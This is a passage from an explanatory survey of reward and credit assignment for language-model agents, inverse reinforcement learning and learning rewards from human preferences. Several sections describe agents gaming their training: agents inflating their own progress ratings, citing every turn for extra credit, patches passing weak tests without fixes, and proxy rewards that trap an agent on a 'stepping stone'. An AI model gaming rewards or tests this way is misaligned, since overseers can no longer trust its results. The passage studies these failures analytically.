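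credit = log P(success from next state) − log P(success from current state)

Like RUDDER, GraphHCA rewards changes in a forecast, but it measures them on a logarithmic scale and gets the forecast by counting. It merges the attempts in a group into one map, where attempts that reach the same state share a point. It then works backwards from the passes and failures to estimate the chance of success at each point, with a 5% discount per step so that detours lower the estimate.

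Suppose again that two of eight attempts pass. Four attempts start by opening the fridge, and two of these pass. The other four start with a cupboard, and all of them fail. Ignoring the discount, the chance of success is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after the fridge and 0 after the cupboard. The method replaces 0 with 0.01 so that the logarithm is defined. GraphHCA then standardises the credits of all actions taken from the same state, which gives +1 for the fridge and −1 for the cupboard. It adds these standardised credits to the GRPO advantages.

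| First step and final result | GRPO | GraphHCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fridge, pass | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Fridge, failure | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| Cupboard, failure | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The method now reinforces opening the fridge even in the attempts that later failed. If all eight attempts fail, though, the estimated chance of success is 0 everywhere, so the method provides no learning signal.

This table gives the success rates for HCAPO and GraphHCA, each beside the GRPO baseline from its own paper. All models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

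| Task and parameters | GRPO baseline for HCAPO | HCAPO | GRPO baseline for GraphHCA | GraphHCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 87.0% | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 68.5% | 64.1% | 81.3% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 82.4% |

On WebShop with the larger model, the GRPO baseline for GraphHCA is higher than HCAPO's own result, so HCAPO's gain of 7.7 points there is weak evidence for hindsight. GraphHCA's lead depends on the task. On ALFWorld, it beats the best other step-level method by 4.7 and 2.8 points. On WebShop, it ties with GraphGPO with the smaller model and leads by 0.4 points with the larger. GraphGPO credits a step for shortening the path to success. When Fan and colleagues ran GraphGPO on WebShop with the smaller model, they got 73.8% instead of 81.3%,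 a bigger difference than most of the gaps between step-level methods.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines two existing kinds of credit, an advantage for the whole attempt and GiGPO's step-level advantage. GACA gives the step-level advantage more weight when a response is more surprising, meaning that the model assigned it a lower probability. A response of average surprise gets a step-level weight of 0.75, and one twice as surprising gets 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, against 93.1% with the best fixed mix and 88.5% when the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt. It therefore seems to matter which steps get more weight. But the 96.9% comes from a single training run, at the checkpoint with the best validation score, so it doesn't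 measure how much results vary between runs.

### Extra credit for cited turns: Self-Credit

In long searches, the record of an attempt outgrows what the model can read at once. The usual remedy is to have the agent summarize the record, and *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses these summaries to assign credit. Its agents answer BrowseComp-Plus questions, which require many searches of a fixed collection of documents. When the record reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that alone. It must end the summary by naming the few turns, usually two to five, whose findings were decisive.

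The basic rule multiplies the advantage of a cited turn in a passing attempt by 1.5. Used alone, this rule can reinforce useless steps. Suppose all eight attempts make the same search and cite it, and two of them pass. Under GRPO without the extra credit, the search's advantages sum to zero across the eight attempts. With the extra credit, they sum to 2 × 2.60 − 6 × 0.58, or about +1.7, although the search made no difference to the result. An agent might also cite every turn to get the extra credit.

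Self-Credit therefore compares the citations across all the attempts at a question. Two searches match if the documents they return largely overlap. The multiplier for a cited turn depends on which attempts cite a matching one:

| Attempts that cite a matching turn | Multiplier in a passing attempt | Multiplier in a failing attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more passes, no failures | 2.5 | – |
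| Two or more failures, no passes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Both passes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| One attempt only | 1.5 | 1 |

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary advantage, so a useless step in a success still gets +1.73.

On 83 test questions, Self-Credit averaged 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model, against 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Some of this gain comes from the summaries, which the GRPO agents didn't write. SUPO, which also uses summaries but credits every turn equally, reached 32.1% and 36.9%, so the gain from credit assignment is closer to 8 to 10 points. The best competing method at the larger size, ECHO, reached 41.4%, about five questions behind Self-Credit when averaged over three runs. Yin and colleagues also trained a smaller model for web research, which scored 39.2% on GAIA, against 34.3%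 for GRPO, and 16.7% on xBench-DeepSearch, against 12.0% for the best competing method.

### When the learner helps decide which steps to pay

*From Reasoning to Agentic* describes using language models to critique intermediate steps as having no direct counterpart in earlier reinforcement learning. GraphHCA does not use such critics and assigns credit entirely from recorded outcomes. In HCAPO and Self-Credit, the model being trained helps assign credit, so its errors in assigning credit can carry over into what it learns.

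Both methods limit the harm from a model's mistaken assessments. Self-Credit multiplies advantages by positive numbers, so the agent's assessment can never cause training to reinforce a failure. In HCAPO, the model's assessment can only add credit within a successful attempt.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, add the agent's ratings of its own progress to the reward. Before each action, the agent rates its progress as positive, neutral or negative, which is worth 0.1, 0 or −0.1. Success is typically worth 1. In a WebShop attempt of 15 steps, rating every step positive would add 1.5, so at full weight an agent that did this and failed would outscore one that succeeded and rated every step neutral. The same training also adjusts how the agent rates its progress, which gives it a direct incentive to inflate the ratings.

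Wang and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on when the ratings counted as reward. A small model reached 49.2% when its ratings only guided its next action, and 39.7% when they also counted as reward from the start. It reached 56.3% when the ratings began to count at step 40 of 100 and stopped counting by step 80. Wang and colleagues attribute the 39.7% result to early ratings that were not yet reliable. Inflated ratings could also have lowered the score, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers withdraw the extra reward before the end because it would otherwise steer the final policy away from the real task.

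The agent in *My FAULT* has less incentive to judge itself favorably. After each attempt, it lists its errors, with the step and an exact quotation for each, and a program checks that the quotation is there. The penalty for each type of error then depends on outcomes, so a type that is more common in failures than in passes of the same task gets a larger penalty. Training doesn't adjust the text of these diagnoses, so the agent gets no direct benefit from reporting fewer errors. The total penalty stays smaller than the difference between success and failure.

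A judgement can teach a model bad habits even when it can't reverse the outcome. When Yin and colleagues removed the comparison between attempts but kept the extra credit for citations, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 28.9% of the questions, compared with 32.1% for SUPO, which gives every turn equal credit. When they removed only the penalty for repeated failures, the model answered 26.5%. This version searched too much and failed to commit to an answer, which they think happened because it was chasing the extra credit.

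An outside judge removes the incentive for self-praise but can still distort what the agent learns. Fan and colleagues had a separate general-purpose model estimate the probability that each step made progress. They add this estimate to the advantage and acknowledge that doing so can change the policy that training produces. On WebShop, an untrained agent chooses wrong options and buys wrong products, so the judge gave low scores to buying and high scores to searching and going back. Using those scores directly would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues found this problem before any training by averaging the scores for each kind of action. They then compared each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. With that change, the method beat GRPO on WebShop by 13.1 points.

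The papers differ in how well they test the judgements themselves. Tan and colleagues report that redundant actions became rarer during training, but they count an action as redundant when the model gives it a low hindsight score, so the measure would also improve if the model simply became more confident in its usual actions. Their step counts are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's scores. Agents trained with HCAPO ended up taking about 5.8 steps per attempt on WebShop, against about 7.8 for agents trained with GRPO.

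Yin and colleagues checked the citations against an independent standard, the documents that BrowseComp-Plus marks as containing each answer. They compared the cited turns with the turns whose searches found such a document, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.7%, against 43.1% for citing every turn and 32.8% for citing at random. The citations are clearly informative, though many are wrong.

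For *My FAULT*, a separate language model marked the decisive error in each failed attempt without seeing the penalties. The researchers then ranked the steps by penalty and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the marked step, so a perfect ranking would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. The test is independent of the agent under training, but blind spots that language models share could still affect it. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn more generally that training and evaluation can be wrong in the same way if they rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

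### From short tasks to longer ones

Step-level credit should help more on longer tasks, and there is some evidence that it does. FAULT's advantage over ordinary GRPO and GiGPO was largest on ALFWorld, smaller on WebShop and smallest on search questions. On the search questions, it scored 1.9 points lower than GRPO and 2.7 points lower than GiGPO when all three started from the same specially prepared model. These tasks differ in more than length, so the pattern is only suggestive.

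None of the tasks is long by the standards of office work or programming. WebShop ends after 15 steps, and the search questions in the HCAPO experiments end after four turns. The agents trained with Self-Credit took about 38 turns on average, so this result is the most relevant to longer work.

Methods that rely on repeated states may not work on tasks where states rarely recur. On ALFWorld, many attempts pass through the same kitchen in the same condition, but on the open web two agents rarely see exactly the same thing. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, GiGPO scored 13.3% on GAIA, well below GRPO's 34.3% and even below the untrained model's 23.4%. GraphHCA also needs states to recur. If a state occurs only once in a group, its step-level credit is 0 and only the GRPO advantage remains. On coding tasks, two agents that edit different lines of the same file are in different states, so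 GraphHCA would need a looser definition of a state.

Self-Credit avoids this by matching the results of actions, such as the documents a search returns. But it assumes that each turn contributes to the result independently of the others. Yin and colleagues call this an approximation, because an agent can only open a document that an earlier search has found. The assumption would be much less accurate in a long programming task, where one early design decision can determine whether a hundred later edits are useful.

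Longer tasks are also harder to check. According to Chen and colleagues, a substantial share of the reported solutions on SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems, reflect weak tests or leaked training data rather than real fixes. If a patch passes a weak test without fixing the fault, all of these methods treat it as a success, and those that credit individual steps may most strongly reinforce the steps that got it past the test.

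## Inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour

The methods for spreading credit all start from a score, even if it comes late and only once, but for many tasks nobody can write a score down. A reward function for driving would need a weight for every factor that matters on the road, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. But competent drivers are easy to find, and their choices reflect whatever weights they use. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such choices that would explain them. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train an agent to maximise that function.

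*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it for control systems in 1964. The standard machine learning formulation comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

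An expert's choice can give an observer information about a delayed outcome before it happens. When a driver leaves the motorway to avoid a traffic jam, the time saved only shows up half an hour later, but an observer can learn from the turn immediately. However, this information is only as reliable as the driver's forecast.

### When a reward explains a policy

Ng and Russell's basic version assumes that the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the discount factor γ, and the probability of each next state after each action. The reward depends only on the state. Write a₁ for the expert's action in each state, P with an action as subscript for the table of next-state probabilities under that action, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, each entry of this list is at least zero:

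(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The vector (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state for an agent that copies the expert. The condition therefore means that, from every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other action.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and an expert who always goes to B and stays there. With γ = 0.9, room B has a value of 10R_B and room A has a value of R_A + 9R_B. The expert is optimal if B's value is at least as large as A's, which reduces to R_B ≥ R_A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B meet this condition, and so do 5 and 5.1, −3 and −2, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward is always a solution, because every state then has a value of zero and any policy is optimal.

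To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They look for the reward that makes the expert's action better than the next-best action by the largest total margin, and subtract a penalty for large rewards:

Σₛ [Q(s, expert's action) − highest Q(s, any other action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and copying the expert afterwards. A cap on the size of each reward keeps the margin from growing without limit. In the two rooms, the margins add up to 1.8 × (R_B − R_A). With a cap of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 1, the best rewards are 1 for B and −1 for A. If λ is above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and the best rewards are again zero in both rooms.

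The expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer rewards of 1 and −1 to rewards of 0 and 1. Ng and Russell describe the margin and the penalty as heuristics and, according to The Gradient, expected other heuristics to be useful too. Their rule prefers rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, which suits a maze with one goal better than it suits driving.

It is more realistic to assume that the observer has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. The reward is then modelled as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. An algorithm for this case finds weights under which the expert does better than a set of other policies, trains a new policy to maximise the resulting reward, adds that policy to the set and repeats.

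### Experts who make mistakes

Real drivers miss turnings. If no useful reward makes the observed behaviour optimal, a method that looks for the largest margin has little to work with. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume an expert who usually picks good routes and sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of a route ζ depends on its total reward:

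P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z

Here f_ζ counts the features of the route, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, θ contains the reward for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Of the many distributions over routes that match the expert's average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

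The observer adjusts the weights until the model's predictions match the drivers' behaviour exactly. If drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the weight for left turns goes down. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it would make every route equally likely. The observer can also use drivers' mistakes to infer how strong a preference is. If three drivers in four take the motorway and one takes the only alternative, the rewards of the two routes differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If drivers never erred, they would all take the better route, and the observer would learn only which route was better.

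All of this depends on having the right model of the expert's mistakes. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, adds noise to each action. The expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the driver first chooses between the shared road and the separate one, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

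The method was tested on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the other 7,403. In 53.0% of these, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 46.6% for a maximum-margin method and 43.1% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

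The approach is still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to fraudsters, whose aims the analyst wants to understand but not adopt.

### Routes in Google Maps

The Google Maps project applied IRL to a road network of about 200 million states. The researchers trained on 110 million routes that users had driven and validated on another 10 million. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every road segment. The final training run was spread over a large cluster and used as much computing time as a single graphics processor would provide in 1.4 years.

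A route counted as correct only if it matched the user's route perfectly. On that measure, the share of correct driving routes worldwide rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an improvement of about 16% on the existing method, which took the fastest route and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. For mopeds and scooters, the improvement was about 24%. The researchers compared more methods in nine metropolitan areas:

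| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| New IRL method, simple linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, largest reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| New IRL method, largest reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The new method assumes that drivers weigh many routes over the next few road segments and take the best path beyond that. With a horizon of ten segments, it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Its accuracy came mostly from the larger reward model, and the new algorithm contributed very little.

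A reward learned for each road segment can reflect things other than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This improved the recommendations, but the large reward offset a map error and doesn't show that drivers especially liked the road. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect users' true preferences. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on. Some were presumably following routes Google Maps had suggested, in which case a match between the model's route and the driver's partly measures agreement with earlier recommendations.

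None of this matters much for predicting routes, because the learned reward only has to reproduce the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish this kind of use from attempts to find out what a person actually prefers, where the reward itself has to be right.

### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

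In chess, a penalty of 0.9 for losing the queen made the program avoid a sacrifice that would have won more games. A small change makes the penalty harmless. Let Φ(s) be 0.9 while the program has its queen, 0 when it doesn't, and 0 once the game is over. Each move from state s to state s′ now earns an additional reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a program loses 0.9 when it sacrifices its queen, or at the end of the game if it keeps her. This lowers the total reward of every game by exactly 0.9, so the best moves stay the same. The method is called potential-based shaping, an older alternative to RUDDER, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best actions unchanged in every environment, whatever the potential.

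Shaping is safe for a designer because it doesn't change the player's moves, but for the same reason an observer can't tell from behaviour alone what the player values as an end and what it values only as a means. A player who cares only about winning and a player with the shaped reward make the same moves, so no number of games would show whether the player values the queen for its own sake.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains when the observer has unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β, or one who follows a version of the maximum-entropy model, two rewards fit the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping and what the paper calls S′-redistribution. A wider range of rewards fits the behaviour of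 an expert who makes no mistakes.

Reward can be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the expert's behaviour, because only the action's average reward affects the choice. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for sun and 0 for rain have the same average as a reward of 1 for either, so an expert would act the same way under both reward functions. In a place where the sun shines 80% of the time, the averages are 1.6 and 1. An agent offered a guaranteed reward of 1.2 instead would refuse it under the first reward function and accept it under the second.

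Ambiguity about the expert's reward function is harmless if the agent works in the expert's environment, because all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policies there. In a new environment, it can do serious damage. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, some reward function fits the expert's behaviour perfectly and gives the actions whose consequences have changed whatever average rewards one chooses. This weakens a common argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a copied policy does. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) addresses the same difficulty by considering which policy to deploy when only the demonstrations are available.

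One way to get a single answer is to add a convention. Economists who study the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, often fix the reward of one reference action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that an outside option might reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. With such a convention, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers the reward using standard prediction methods and proves error bounds for a limited amount of data. These bounds apply only to the reward that satisfies the convention, so if the outside option is pleasant in some states and unpleasant in others, the method will estimate the wrong reward function, even if the bounds are tight.

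Watching the expert in several environments gives more information about its reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the reward, which they consider superficial, from ambiguity that new environments can remove. If the observer can put the expert in any environment, the number of environments needed to remove the second kind grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but few observers have that much control. Other kinds of data, such as comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, can also narrow the range of possible reward functions.

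### Patience or a better prize

Delay adds another ambiguity when the expert's discount factor is unknown. Suppose an expert passes up a reward of 1 now for another reward three steps later. If the discount factor is 0.9, the later reward counts for 0.9³, or 0.729, of its size, so it must be at least 1/0.729, or about 1.37. If the discount factor is 0.5, the later reward counts for only 0.125 of its size, so it must be at least 8. We cannot tell from the choice alone whether the expert is patient and the later reward is slightly larger, or the expert is impatient and the later reward is much larger.

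Most IRL algorithms avoid the problem by taking the discount factor as given. If that factor is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. For example, if the expert's discount factor is 0.5 and a prize is worth 8, an observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 could infer that the prize is worth 1.37. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then has to choose between a reward of 1 now and the same prize in five steps. If the agent uses the inferred value of 1.37, the prize's discounted value is 0.81, so the agent would take the immediate reward. If it uses the true value of 8, the discounted value is 4.7, so it would wait.

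Changing the delay can distinguish the two experts, whereas repeated observations of the same choice would not. Suppose both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The patient expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and a prize worth 2, and the impatient one has a discount factor of 0.5 and a prize worth 11.66. With a delay of three steps, both prizes have a discounted value of 1.458, so both experts wait 61% of the time. If the delay increases to four steps, the patient expert waits 58% of the time and the impatient one 43%. This calculation assumes that β and the size of the immediate reward are known, and that both experts discount at a constant rate.

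Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that an observer can typically identify a reward function from noisily rational behaviour seen under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers two experts who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. In practice, the main difficulty would be knowing that two people who differ in patience want the same things.

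### People who change their minds

Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its size. This can reverse a person's preferences as time passes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

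A resolute person keeps to the plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership. Discounting by a constant factor is the only kind of discounting under which all three always act the same way.

If an IRL algorithm assumes a constant discount factor and is applied to the naïve person's behaviour, it has to find a reward that makes buying a membership and going home the best plan. It would infer that the person likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind the cost.

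Evans and others addressed this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) by building the bias into the model. Their method considers hyperbolic discounting as one possible explanation of the behaviour and infers the person's biases and preferences together. This removes the crude mistake about the membership, but Skalse and Abate show that it can't remove all of the ambiguity, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. The following two people are both naïve, with k = 1:

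| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

To both people, buying the membership looks 1 better than going home, but once they have bought it, exercising looks 1 worse than going home. They will therefore behave identically, even in how often they make mistakes. Suppose an assistant tries to help each of them do what would be best with a constant discount factor of 0.9. The first should exercise, for a return of 8.9. The second should buy the membership and go home, for a return of 1, because exercising would reduce the return to 0.1. The assistant can't tell from their behaviour which person it is helping.

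Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the gym example arises in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length. In these environments, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under the constant discount factor, unless that factor equals the person's own discount for a one-step delay, which is 0.5 in the gym. An assistant also has to decide whether constant discounting is the right standard, and it can't determine that from the person's behaviour either.

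### Separating errors from preferences

In the gym example, the observer knows what kind of mistake to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer knows the behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

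Their first result is that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce that behaviour. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy an agent then follows on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The usual response to a problem like this is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any can be:

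- The reward is always 0, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation has to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the three explanations needs only a few more lines than that shortest program.

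A realistic explanation probably needs far more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would need to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann state the need for this extra detail as a conjecture, because they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

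Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a chess player loses most games, the obvious explanation is that the player wants to win and plays badly. Another is that the player wants to lose and has a planner that works against that goal. Both explanations produce the same moves, and written as a program, the second needs only two more minus signs than the first.

The proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but such a language would need the answer built in. Their result applies when an agent is supposed to do better than the person it learned from. An agent that helps the chess player, for example, would have to know whether to suggest better moves or worse ones. The result doesn't affect route prediction, since a navigation app can copy the behaviour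 without explaining it.

Observing the expert in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because the planner could be just as perverse in all of them. The observer needs an assumption about planners or rewards that doesn't come from the expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Asking people about their own mistakes is of limited help, since even the order of the questions can change their answers.

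One such assumption is that the expert is noisily rational, meaning that they choose better moves more often than worse ones. This rules out the explanation that a player who usually makes winning moves wants to lose. But it treats a systematic bias as evidence of a preference, so somebody who makes the same mistake every day seems to want the result. A later approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The same line of work also learns the planner from examples in which the reward is already known. The observer can then see how the person's choices differ from the best ones and use this to infer rewards elsewhere, provided that the person makes the same kinds of mistake in both places.

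## Learning a reward function from human comparisons of short clips

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a one-legged robot's backflip, but most people can tell a good one from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents from such judgements. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one in each. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise it.

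### From choices to rewards

The network, or reward model, gives each step of a clip a reward r̂. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the total for each clip determines how often people prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ in clip 2)]

If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference for a clip never exceeds 95%, however large the gap between the totals.

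The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each result with human raters comes from a single run. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing for an Atari game.

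Raters kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly.

A trained reward model scores every step, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a delayed reward. But the raters must judge whether the early steps were useful.

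### Raters who look ahead

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes any, so agents learned slowly when trained on the real score or on computer-generated choices that compared only the points in each clip. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed the one trained on the real score with the same learning algorithm.

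The instructions told raters to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". A rater may still favour a clip in which a car closes in on the one ahead, because overtaking may follow. The formula has no term for what happens after the clip, so it attributes the whole judgement to reward earned within it. The reward model then learns to treat expected future reward as immediate reward, and the agent pursues closing in for its own sake.

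*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where thinking about what happens after the clips end changes which one a person prefers. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because it ends before the crash, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape. Most people would presumably still prefer the second.

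They also tested this on fifty people, who learned the rules of a delivery game, including every reward, and made 1,812 usable choices between clips. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, participants were more likely to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. A model that included these prospects predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for rewards alone and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, but it's direct evidence that people look ahead even when they know the exact reward for each step.

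*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites different evidence, a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that their method rewards behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But that suggestion was about robots trained on 1,400 computer-generated choices, which depended only on the reward within each clip, not on what might follow. A likelier explanation is that useful behaviour and its reward often appear in the same clip, and the network assigns reward to both. If so, a reward model can learn to reward behaviour that is only a means to reward, even when raters follow their instructions perfectly.

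### Stuck on the stepping stone

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the three-state example to show how much harm this can do. In the example, an agent must cross a stepping stone with reward −1 to reach a goal with reward M. If ε is the chance of leaving the common state on each step, an agent that always moves on earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is 0.97 for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

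Because this task never ends, the value V of a state is the total amount by which future rewards exceed that average. Only differences in value matter, so the common state can have a value of 0. The goal then has a value of 100 − 0.97 = 99.03, and the stepping stone has a value of 99.03 − 1 − 0.97 = 97.06. The stepping stone is unpleasant in itself, but it is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away.

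A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward with value if, for some positive scale c and some shift k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. This table shows the proxies for three degrees, with c = 1 and k = 0:

| Reward function | Common state | Stepping stone | Goal | Average when always moving on | Average when staying on the stepping stone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
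| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy, β = 0.02 | 0 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Proxy, β = 0.03 | 0 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Proxy, β = 1 | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

Moving on is still the best policy with 2% conflation, but with 3%, the best policy under the proxy is to reach the stepping stone and stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 on every step.

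The paper proves three theorems:

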